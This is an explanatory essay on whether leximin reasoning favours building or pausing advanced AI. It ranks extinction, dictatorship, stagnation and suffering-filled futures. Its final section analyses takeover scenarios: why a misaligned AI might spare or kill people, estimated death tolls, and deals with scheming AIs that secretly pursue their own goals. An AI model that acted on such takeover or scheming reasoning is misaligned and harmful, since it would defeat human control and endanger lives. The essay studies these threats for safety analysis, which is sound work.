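# The second-worst outcomes of building or pausing advanced AI

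## How leximin compares options that can both end in extinction

Leximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser knows the possible outcomes of each but not how likely they are. The chooser first compares the worst possible outcome of each option. If those are equally bad, the chooser compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on until the first difference, which decides the choice. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin". "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the first letter that differs determines which of two words comes first.

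Some of those who want governments to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, base their case on human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, argues for a global halt on the ground that humanity would probably fail if it had to face smarter-than-human AI soon, most of all by losing control of the systems. Anyone who wanted to avoid the worst case would favour the halt if extinction could come only from building AI, but a halt can also end in extinction, so the worst cases are tied. Leximin is a natural next step for a person in that position, since it keeps the attention on bad outcomes and compares the second-worst ones.

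### Options, states and outcomes

An option is a course of action open to the chooser. Building means continuing to develop and deploy AI up to and beyond human level without a deliberate halt. Pausing means an enforced international halt, brief or indefinite, to frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems). A company that slows down while ahead of its competitors does not count as pausing, nor does a single government that imposes a domestic moratorium.

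A state is a way the world might be that the chooser does not control and that helps determine how an option turns out. For example, states can differ in whether methods for controlling AI still work on systems cleverer than their makers, or in whether some country would run a secret AI programme during a pause. An outcome is what results from taking an option in a given state. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Eric Maskin (1979) formally defines an option as a function that assigns an outcome to every state on an exhaustive list.

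Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Leximin is maximin with a tie-breaker. If the outcomes of option A, ordered from worst to best, are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and those of option B are b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, maximin compares only a₁ and b₁. Leximin finds the first place k where the two lists differ and ranks A above B if aₖ is better than bₖ. Maskin analysed leximin as a rule for choice under ignorance, and Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, compared it with maximin and another cautious rule.

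Many people know maximin from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it as a standard of fairness that asks a society to do as well as it can by its worst-off members. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned that this standard and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The lists compared here contain possible outcomes, not people.

People usually apply the uncertainty rule under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which they can name the bad outcomes of an action but cannot assign them probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes how tempting maximin is under these conditions and lists AI as a problem that may involve them.

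### Why extinction stands on both lists

Developers could cause human extinction by building an AI system that is more capable than people, has different goals from the ones they intended, and cannot be corrected. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports that AI researchers in surveys regard extinction as a plausible result of AI development, and that hundreds of them signed a statement placing the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The article is sceptical and argues that killing the whole species would not be easy. That is a reason to assign extinction a lower probability, but not obviously a reason to exclude it from the possible outcomes.

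The list of outcomes for pausing need not include extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers whether to sign a treaty against artificial superintelligence, such as the global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper lists human extinction as the result of wrongly refusing to sign. It lists the results of a mistaken halt as lost economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and the danger of falling behind countries that stay outside the treaty or break it. With lists like these, maximin is enough to select the halt.

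In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) denies that forgoing superintelligence is a safe baseline. Part of the argument is that about 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that advanced AI could cure disease and ageing. Those deaths do not amount to extinction, because new generations replace the dead. But Bostrom also lists fourteen ways that a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Some of these could cause human extinction, so it belongs on the list of possible outcomes of pausing. Many of the others would be far less severe, such as pointless bureaucracy, recession or a backlash against safety researchers. A few would do lasting political or technological damage, such as a control apparatus that drifts towards totalitarian rule or a temporary moratorium that becomes permanent.

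Work on advanced AI could continue despite a pause, either underground or in less cooperative countries. Bostrom notes that an international agreement creates a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and includes a situation where both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race to a risky victory while it holds back. A government that has this fear and is bound by a treaty has a motive to build in secret.

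A pause may also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Bostrom worries that hardware and algorithms would keep improving while AI development stands still. When governments lift the pause, developers could use all that progress at once, without anyone having learned from living with weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, when no government can control them.

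Extinction could also come from a cause unrelated to AI. A pause means the world faces other dangers for longer without the help that more advanced AI might have given, and Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive.

Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and his paper gives no odds for any of the fourteen failures. But the case for putting extinction on the pausing list does not depend on sharing his preferences. Covert work and a sudden jump kill people the same way building does, through an AI that nobody can control. Someone who thinks building could kill everyone therefore has to grant that a failed pause could too, unless they are sure the pause would hold until the technical problem is solved. This is even clearer for a brief pause, because building resumes when it ends. A pause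 might make extinction far less likely, which is the main benefit its supporters claim, but maximin and leximin do not take that into account.

### A worked example

Suppose we score every outcome from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best available future). The scores below are invented, and the bottom row changes one of them.

| Option | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
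| Building | 0 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Pausing | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Building, after a change of mind | 0 | 25 | 60 | 100 |

Putting extinction at the bottom of both lists assumes that nothing is worse, which some people deny. Giving it the same score on both also assumes that it is equally bad whatever causes it and whenever it happens.

Under maximin, the options tie because the worst outcome of each is 0. Leximin then compares the second-worst outcomes, 10 for building and 20 for pausing, and ranks pausing higher. The comparison stops there, so building's outcomes of 60 and 100 don't affect the ranking. A simple average would rank building higher, with 42.5 for building and 27.5 for pausing.

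Suppose the chooser raises the value of building's second-worst outcome from 10 to 25. That outcome might be an AI takeover that most people survive, and the chooser might now think the survivors would live better than it first seemed. Changing this one judgement makes leximin pick building instead of pausing, because 25 is higher than pausing's 20.

Leximin uses only the order of the scores. The original example contains seven different outcomes, counting extinction once. If the chooser replaced their scores with ranks from 1 (worst) to 7, building would become (1, 2, 6, 7) and pausing (1, 3, 4, 5), and leximin would still favor pausing. The chooser therefore only has to judge which of two catastrophes is worse, not how many times worse it is. The drawback is that a tiny difference between the second-worst outcomes outweighs any difference between the better ones. If building's second-worst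 outcome scored 19.9, just below pausing's, and its best scored a million, leximin would still favor pausing.

Leximin also ignores probabilities. If extinction had an even chance under building and one chance in a thousand under pausing, leximin would treat the two worst outcomes as tied and compare the next-worst ones. This is probably the hardest feature of the rule to accept. Its defenders can reply that nobody has trustworthy numbers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes 15% as an estimate of the tail risk of a catastrophic outcome, but warns of significant model uncertainty in the studies behind it. Yet a person without figures may still be confident that extinction is more likely under one option than the other. *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information* (Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester, 2012) develops rules that use partial knowledge of likelihoods, for a chooser who can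 order each option's outcomes from most to least likely. That chooser cannot compare likelihoods across options, though, so even those rules cannot take into account a belief that building is more likely than pausing to cause extinction.

### One entry per state or one per kind of outcome

The example didn't specify whether each entry on a list stands for a state or a kind of outcome. If entries stand for states, an outcome appears once for every state that leads to it. If they stand for kinds of outcome, it appears only once. This choice affects leximin but not maximin, because maximin depends only on the worst entry, which stays the same however often it is repeated.

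Suppose the revised scores, under which building wins, cover four states, one fatal under building and a different one fatal under pausing. In the state that is fatal under building, people lose control of AI, and pausing would have scored 20. People could lose control in two ways: the AI might deceive its makers, or thieves might copy it and set it loose. Both would be fatal, so the state can be split in two. This describes the same world in more detail, but building's list becomes (0, 0, 25, 60, 100) and pausing's becomes (0, 20, 20, 40, 50). Building's second-worst outcome is now extinction, which loses to pausing's 20, so pausing wins without any comparison of lesser catastrophes.

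A supporter of building can use the same tactic. Pausing wins with the original scores. But if the state that is fatal under pausing is divided into a secret AI project and an engineered pandemic, and building scores 10 in both, then building has (0, 10, 10, 60, 100) and pausing has (0, 0, 20, 40, 50). Building now wins because its second-worst score is 10 and pausing's is 0.

Maskin discusses the condition that dividing a state into several should not affect the choice, and regards it as the property that best captures complete ignorance. Maximin meets this condition, but leximin in general does not. Leximin does meet a weaker version, which covers only cases where no outcome of one option is exactly as good as an outcome of another. In those cases the worst outcomes differ, so the first comparison settles the choice and repeated outcomes cannot matter. Building and pausing can both end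 in extinction, so the weaker version does not cover them.

The alternative is to rank sets of outcomes. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) survey this approach and describe a version of leximin for sets, which they credit to Pattanaik and Peleg. Each set is listed from worst outcome to best, with each outcome appearing once. If two lists match to the end of the shorter one, the longer list ranks higher, because its remaining outcomes are better than all those already matched. Barberà and colleagues accept that the approach discards information about how many states lead to an outcome and which ones they are. They reply that the number may reflect no more than an "arbitrary subdivision of otherwise indistinguishable states".

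Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues place both Maskin's work and that of Barberà and Jackson in the tradition that works with states. They also give a practical reason for using sets instead: in complicated problems, it may be impossible to identify the states or to say which outcome belongs to which. Advanced AI fits this description. Experts can name the main ways in which things might end, but there is no agreed list of states and no prospect of one soon. This report therefore counts each kind of outcome once on each option's list. When both lists include extinction, leximin compares extinction with extinction once, then compares the worst remaining outcome on each list, which is that option's second-worst outcome.

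The comparison is still somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as the same kind. A takeover that leaves billions of people alive and one that leaves a few thousand could count as one outcome or two. If they count as two, the one with fewer survivors becomes the candidate for second-worst outcome.

### How plausible an outcome must be to go on a list

Leximin also needs a standard of plausibility that an outcome must meet before it counts. Without one, an opponent of almost any policy, such as a new vaccine or a trade agreement, could tell a story in which it kills everyone. Every option would then have extinction as its worst outcome, so maximin could never be used to choose between options, and leximin would compare second-worst outcomes that were just as fanciful.

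The height of the bar can change the answer. With the original scores, if extinction passes the test only for building, building's worst listed score is 0 and pausing's is 20, so maximin picks pausing. If it passes only for pausing, building's worst listed score is 10 and pausing's is 0, so maximin picks building. If it passes for neither, maximin compares the second-worst outcomes, 10 for building and 20 for pausing, and picks pausing, as leximin does when extinction passes for both.

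Likelihood therefore still matters, but only in whether it reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one chance in a thousand. A pause with one chance in 900 of ending in extinction would tie with building under maximin, while a pause with one chance in 1,100 would beat it. Any sharp threshold has this effect, and nobody has found a principled way to set one. Writers on the precautionary principle, the idea that serious threats justify protective measures before the science is settled, have the same difficulty. They agree that far-fetched dangers should not count but disagree about how to recognise them. Some would require less evidence as the harm grows, provided the danger meets a minimum threshold first.

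A usable test of whether building or pausing could lead to an outcome is whether informed people find each step of some route to it credible. The test should be the same for both options, because people can be tempted to demand proof of dangers they doubt when they would accept a story about ones they fear.

Extinction from building passes a test of that kind, given how many AI researchers take it seriously. The evidence for extinction from pausing is weaker. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but this is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers mild failures as well as fatal ones. If we take the 15% chance of an AI catastrophe, and guess that a pause has a one in ten chance of failing and leading to the same AI anyway, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 1.5%. The chance of extinction would be lower, since not every catastrophe kills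 everyone, but it would have to be much lower before a careful person could ignore it. Someone who is confident that a pause would hold, and that no pandemic or war could kill everyone in the meantime, may reasonably leave extinction off the list of outcomes for pausing. For that person, maximin already favours pausing, so there is no need to compare the second-worst outcomes.

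## What makes one catastrophe worse than another

To use leximin, a chooser has to judge which of two catastrophes is worse, but the rule doesn't say how. People who rank catastrophes short of extinction mostly use five standards: how many people die, how well the survivors live, how free they are, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and how good the long-run future could still become. These standards often conflict. A pandemic that kills 90% of the world's people, after which the survivors slowly rebuild, is worse in deaths than a worldwide dictatorship that takes power without killing anyone and never ends. But the dictatorship is worse in freedom and reversibility.

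| Standard | Pandemic with recovery | Permanent bloodless dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 7.5 billion | None |
| Welfare of survivors | Grief and hardship for generations | Possibly comfortable |
| Freedom | Survivors can regain it | Gone |
| Reversibility | Survivors rebuild | Nobody can undo it |
| Long-run potential | Mostly intact | Lower for good |

The pandemic is worse for deaths and welfare, and the dictatorship is worse for freedom, reversibility and long-run potential. Freedom needs a separate row from welfare because a regime could keep its subjects healthy and content while deciding everything for them. Someone who judges outcomes only by how people feel may see little wrong with such a regime.

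Reversibility matters mainly because it determines how long the other harms last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses it to separate severe disasters from existential ones. The paper does not count a catastrophe as existential if people survive, civilisation keeps or can regain the capacity for a viable future, and people keep or can regain meaningful control over it. The rebuilt civilisation need not resemble today's. By this test, a permanent loss of control is existential even if everyone stays alive and prosperous.

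It can be hard to tell at the time whether a loss is reversible. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for only ten years. The dictator uses those years to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, and during that time obtains AI that can entrench the regime indefinitely.

### Existing people and possible people

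How much the long-term future matters depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting view judges outcomes by what they do to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. An impersonal view judges them by all the value they contain, including the lives of people who will be born only if events take a certain course. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when calculating how long people alive today could expect to live.

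On a person-affecting view, the pandemic is far worse than the dictatorship because it kills nine in ten of the people who exist. The dictatorship leaves them all alive, and most of them would presumably rather be unfree than dead.

Even as its victims accumulate over the centuries, the dictatorship mostly doesn't catch up with the pandemic, because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive, so after some generations the two futures would have no people in common. Somebody born under the dictatorship in 2400 would never have existed if the pandemic had happened instead, so the dictatorship hasn't made that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

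An impersonal view can reverse the ranking. Suppose civilisation would otherwise last a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, and count each normal year as one unit of value. If the pandemic destroyed all value for a thousand years, which is pessimistic, the loss would be 1,000 units. A dictatorship that made every year 5% worse would destroy 50,000 units, and its total loss would exceed the pandemic's after 20,000 years. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how long civilisation would last. If it had only 10,000 years left, the dictatorship would destroy 500 units and the pandemic would be worse on this view too.

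The two views also disagree about how close a catastrophe with survivors can come to being as bad as extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have a very long history. On a person-affecting view, killing the last 1% adds about 80 million deaths to more than 8 billion.

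### Existential catastrophes that people survive

Some catastrophes leave survivors but no good long-run future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts these as existential catastrophes, along with extinction. It defines four classes of existential catastrophe in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

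- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

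An AI takeover with survivors would usually be a flawed realisation. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have conserved giant pandas. Lasting rule by a few people who control AI could also be a flawed realisation, depending on how they used their power. A pause that never ends is permanent stagnation, whether coercion or habit sustains it. A pandemic or nuclear war is also permanent stagnation if the survivors never recover, but falls into none of the four classes if they do.

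The boundary of existential catastrophe is vague. Under Bostrom's definition, an event short of extinction qualifies only if it permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, and it is unclear how much loss is drastic. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers on the subject are not fully clear about which events qualify and do not use uniform terminology.

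On some impersonal views, several candidates for second-worst outcome, if they qualify, are almost as bad as extinction. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If value always increases in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, a pleasant civilisation that stays on Earth forever achieves almost none of the value that was possible. The same is true of a comfortable human reserve inside an otherwise worthless AI civilisation.

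Suppose the best future scores a million and extinction scores 0. A takeover with survivors might then score 200, and permanent stagnation 300. If these were the second-worst outcomes of building and pausing, leximin would favour pausing because of a 100-point difference, one ten-thousandth of the best future's score. A slight misjudgement about either outcome would reverse the verdict, which should worry the chooser. On a person-affecting view, however, both outcomes are much better than extinction, since billions of existing people stay alive.

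### Whether future value is all or nothing

If every existential catastrophe leaves almost nothing, it may seem sensible to treat them all alike. Bostrom has proposed such a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok relies on an assumption they call Dichotomy. The assumption is that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, with few futures in between, and that no action can move the future outside the two clusters.

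Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok recommends the world government. To show what this leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the gain from an action x, compared with doing nothing, into two parts:

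(Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for taking the action and 0 for doing nothing. If K₀ is 100, the world government raises P from 0.99 to 1.00, a gain of (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = 1. It also lowers K from 100 to 95, a loss of 1.00 × (100 − 95) = 5, for a net loss of 4. This matters for pausing AI because an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt might resemble that government.

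One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation would eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might take steps to avoid ever learning it. Such a regime could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted.

Value might instead have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion happy and free people at peace with one another. They grant that, intuitively, no future is so good that we should trade a guarantee of that society for a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But an upper limit on value doesn't imply a lower one, so civilisations that did great harm could fall anywhere below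 the upper limit.

Alternatively, the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a future devoted to anything else would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but say it would not produce two clusters if groups with different values shared the universe. If half the resources went to groups that used them in the best way, the future would have about half its potential value. This objection is strong because it holds even if Dichotomy's defenders are right about what has value.

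MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who gives some credence to both a two-cluster forecast and a spread-out one ends up with a spread-out forecast. They admit that this argument could fail if the best futures would be far better under Dichotomy, since those futures would then dominate the average. Settling this would require a way to compare value across rival moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

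A defender of maxipok can drop Dichotomy and argue that only extinction has lasting effects, because the effects of even world wars and dictatorships fade over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI could make institutions permanent, since a digital enforcer can copy itself, store backups and check that its goals haven't changed. They think some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, objects more narrowly that maxipok may still be a useful rule of thumb even if the strict principle is false.

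The dispute over Dichotomy affects how useful a ranking of second-worst outcomes can be. If Dichotomy is true, then on the impersonal view takeover, dictatorship and stagnation are all nearly as bad as extinction and differ only slightly from one another in value. If it is false, they may differ greatly, and a mild version of one may be much better than a severe version of another. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) expects that a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have had. Even the outcomes higher up each list may therefore be far from the best.

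### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction would end human suffering, but a surviving civilisation could contain lives so bad that the people living them would be better off never having existed. Advanced technology might sustain such lives in huge numbers for a very long time. Researchers call these dangers s-risks, short for suffering risks. If they are right to worry, extinction is no worse than the second-worst outcome.

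MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a vast number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can let this happen or create a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or multiply the number of sufferers by ten. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. They find it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to the number of sufferers, in which case, however bad a future is, a larger one of the same kind would be worse.

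They argue that if goodness has a low ceiling, even a tiny chance of the worst future could give human survival a negative expected value. If a happy society in one solar system is already close to the best possible, while misery could spread to all 10²² star systems, that chance would only have to exceed about one in 10²². They present this as a difficulty for theories with a ceiling, and do not recommend extinction.

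Such a future could be created deliberately. MacAskill and Assadi think there is a small chance that some future actors will try to make things as bad as possible. It could also come about without malice. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the worry that future people might have terrible lives they can't escape, or that humane values might have so little influence that future agents do great harm to other beings. Those beings could include digital minds, if such minds can suffer.

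That article nonetheless concludes that preventing extinction is worthwhile on average. One reason is that many more people want to reduce suffering than to increase it, which makes the worst futures unlikely. Under leximin, though, this reply works only if there is no credible route to a future of vast suffering. There may well be no credible route to deliberate cruelty on a cosmic scale. Suffering that arises as a by-product is harder to dismiss, because people already keep billions of animals in industrial farms without wanting them to suffer.

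Another reply is that joy could be as intense as misery. Among humans, severe pain is much easier to produce than rapture, but MacAskill and Assadi offer an evolutionary explanation. An animal can be killed within minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, while nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time. Minds with a different history might be able to feel joy as intense as their worst pain. This possibility matters to someone who weighs good futures against bad ones, which leximin doesn't do.

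Someone could also hold that no amount of suffering makes a living world worse than a dead one. One reason is that the sufferers might one day free themselves. If the suffering is locked in, that reason no longer applies, and the only one left is the belief that the existence of humanity or its successors has a worth that no suffering can outweigh. This is hard to believe of a world where nearly every life is excruciating.

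Under a strict person-affecting view, it is hard to explain why this suffering would be bad, because most of the sufferers would be possible people, and creating them wouldn't make them worse off than they would have been. Many people who hold such views make an exception and think it is bad to create miserable lives, but not bad to refrain from creating happy ones.

Futures of vast suffering may belong on the lists for both building and pausing, because a pause could fail and leave the world with the same dangerous AI, and a regime that enforced a pause could turn cruel. If the worst such future is equally bad under both options, the lists tie on vast suffering in first place and on extinction in second. Leximin then compares the catastrophes in third place and gives the same verdict as before. If such futures belong only on the list for building, building has the worst possible outcome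 and maximin favours pausing. Someone who is sure that a pause would hold, and that no human regime could cause as much suffering as a superintelligent AI, therefore has a reason to favour pausing without looking further up the lists.

### Whether AI successors have moral value

The tie at the bottom also assumes that extinction is equally bad whatever causes it. A pandemic that killed everyone would end civilisation on Earth, whereas an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if the only goal were the survival of a civilisation that began with humans, work on keeping AI's goals in line with human ones would be unnecessary. An AI takeover would leave such a civilisation in place even if no human survived.

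The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, views AI successors unusually favourably. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and not a rival species. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as humour, friendship, curiosity and a love of liberty, and Hanson expects those AIs to pass these on to the AIs they help build. He compares fear of AI descendants to banning people from leaving Earth in case those in space one day outnumber those at home.

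Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone, and the essay doesn't argue that it would be acceptable if it did. But if AIs are worthy descendants, human extinction is a smaller loss if they flourish afterward than if nothing remains. In a 2016 Econlib comment, in a discussion of computer emulations of human brains, Hanson mocked the idea that only creatures made of the right atoms can be conscious or have moral value as "a bizarrely numerological moral theory".

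Being a descendant in Hanson's sense doesn't obviously give a thing moral value. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson applies the word to any future thing that a present thing causes and resembles, including novels, computer viruses and even kicked pebbles. He considers pebbles poor descendants because they inherit few features and their line soon ends. He considers advanced AIs especially worthy because they inherit much of human culture and could spread widely. Commenters on the post ask why anyone should care about descendants of this kind. This is a fair question, because a thing can inherit a great deal and spread everywhere without its existence being good for anyone.

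A more basic objection is that AI successors may have no experiences. If so, their civilisation would contain nobody for whom life goes well or badly, and if welfare is what matters, its achievements would not make up for that. Hanson's remark about atoms doesn't settle this, because silicon might support experience even if the particular systems that replaced humanity had none. Many philosophers think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of, but they disagree about which kinds of processing are enough.

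AI successors that have experiences might still lack worthwhile aims. Scott Alexander notes in *Should The Future Be Human?* that even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make more. Art and music may instead come from people's drive to signal their qualities to one another, or be accidental by-products of how human brains work, so ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove them. Hanson would reply that AIs are absorbing human culture, including music. That is true of systems that learn from human writing and art, but it doesn't show that the tendency to make art and music would last through many generations of AIs designing AIs, particularly if AIs without it competed better.

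Whether AI successors replace humanity, and how well their lives go, makes little difference on a person-affecting view, since both kinds of extinction kill everyone who exists. On an impersonal view, it can make one extinction worse than the other. Suppose an empty world scores 0 and a world of AI successors scores 5. If building could end only in extinction by AI, while pausing could also end in a pandemic that kills everyone, then the worst outcome of building scores 5 and the worst outcome of pausing scores 0, so maximin favors building. If the successors' world instead scores −5 because it is full of suffering, extinction by AI is the worst outcome, and maximin favors pausing as long as the pause would hold.

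Both verdicts depend on keeping one kind of extinction off one of the lists, which is difficult. A pandemic could kill everyone while AI development continues, perhaps with a pathogen that AI helped to design, and a failed pause could end in extinction by AI. Both kinds then appear on both lists and cancel out. Doubt about machine consciousness also makes it harder to break the tie in favour of building, because AI successors might have no experiences, and a world of them might then be worth no more than an empty one.

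## Takeover by AI that leaves people alive

In a takeover with survivors, AI systems with goals people did not intend gain lasting control, but many or most people live. Some writers call this a partial takeover, but that term can also mean that people keep some territory or resources, or that they keep control of some decisions.

### What "partial" can mean

In the harshest case, people keep only their lives. Suppose an AI disables every army, covers most of the land with factories and power plants, and confines ten million people to sealed cities that it runs. Nothing they decide affects what happens outside.

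People might keep some territory or resources after an AI takeover. An AI could leave Earth to its inhabitants and take the rest of the solar system. Almost everyone would live, people would still own land and elect governments, and daily life might hardly change. Humanity's share of the solar system's resources would still be tiny, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy output.

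Or people might still make some decisions themselves. In British India, hundreds of princes collected taxes and ran courts in their own states while Britain controlled defence and foreign affairs. An AI could likewise let governments run schools, hospitals and local courts while it commanded every army and decided which new AI systems anyone may build.

A real takeover could mix these cases. For example, the people in the sealed cities might run their own schools. In every case, people keep what they have only as long as the AI allows it. If they could defend their share or win back the rest, the AI would not have lasting control.

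### Why an AI might spare people, and why it might not

An AI that took over could lose very little by sparing people, argues AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI with effectively all power would probably expand its industry, and might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere for energy and materials. Greenblatt expects this expansion to kill everyone as a by-product unless the AI had some reason to prevent it. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With a delay of that length, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

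An AI could therefore care about people very slightly and still save them. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so a system might keep a little concern for people even if its main goals were wrong. An AI would also be more likely to spare people if it gained less from each extra unit of resources than from the one before. If such an AI already had a million galaxies, it would lose almost nothing by leaving people one solar system. Forethought's *Project Ideas* discusses this kind of diminishing returns when considering which AI motives would make a loss of human control less bad.

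People might also make a deal with an AI before it is strong enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical company in 2028 that cannot tell whether its current AI is scheming, meaning secretly working towards its own goals. The company could offer the AI something it wants in return for help against later, more dangerous systems. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs don't need inner experiences for this to work, as long as they act as if they can make deals.

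These proposals aim to prevent a takeover, but a bargain could also cover how an AI would treat people if it did gain control. Such a bargain would be hard to trust. A participant in the discussion of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* objects that companies cannot come close to guaranteeing long-term promises to their models. The AI's promise looks even less reliable, since nobody could enforce it after the AI had taken control. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might also have a reason to spare people if aliens or other distant parties who care about humanity might reward it for doing so, but this is very hard to assess.

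Even an AI with some concern for people might let them die. Greenblatt gives three ways this could happen:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it far more than a billionth of what it wants.
- Several AIs compete in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, and any that stopped to protect people would lose a substantial share of resources.
- The AI never gets round to it. Human organisations rarely do a good job of tiny, cheap things that have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI might have the same failing.

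People could also die in the takeover itself. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents might need to kill a great many of them to be sure of winning, and after an incomplete victory it might kill more because they still threatened it. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill people, for instance by starting a pandemic. A much stronger AI would have less need for violence, and it might even benefit from restraint because human allies could be useful to it for a while.

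### How many people would die

The debate over numbers predates Greenblatt. In 2023, *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that an AI would have reasons to kill people, including that leaving clever antagonists behind would be unwise. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. At about that time, Christiano also published guesses of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, which fit the 50% estimate.

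Greenblatt reached a similar figure in 2025 by adding up separate causes. All the estimates below assume that a takeover has happened.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| A motive to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

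The figures for the takeover itself leave out cases where industrial expansion kills everyone. Greenblatt puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25%, and estimates that about 35% of people die on average in the other 75% of cases. Together, these bring expected deaths to about half of humanity. "Death" here includes changes made to a person's mind without consent that are drastic enough to amount to killing the person.

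The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether AIs would care at all about keeping people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to do so and an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough, which together give a chance of about 70%. The possibility that an AI has a stronger motive, or no interest in rapid expansion, raises the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75%.

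One commenter on the post shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions but puts the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter mainly argues that developers would have to get a great deal right for an AI to care about people in a way that was good for them, and that if they had, there would probably have been no takeover. An AI whose training had half worked might satisfy its concern with crude simulations of people who praised it all day. Replacing 85% with 10–15% in the same calculation lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and works from about 70% to about 10%.

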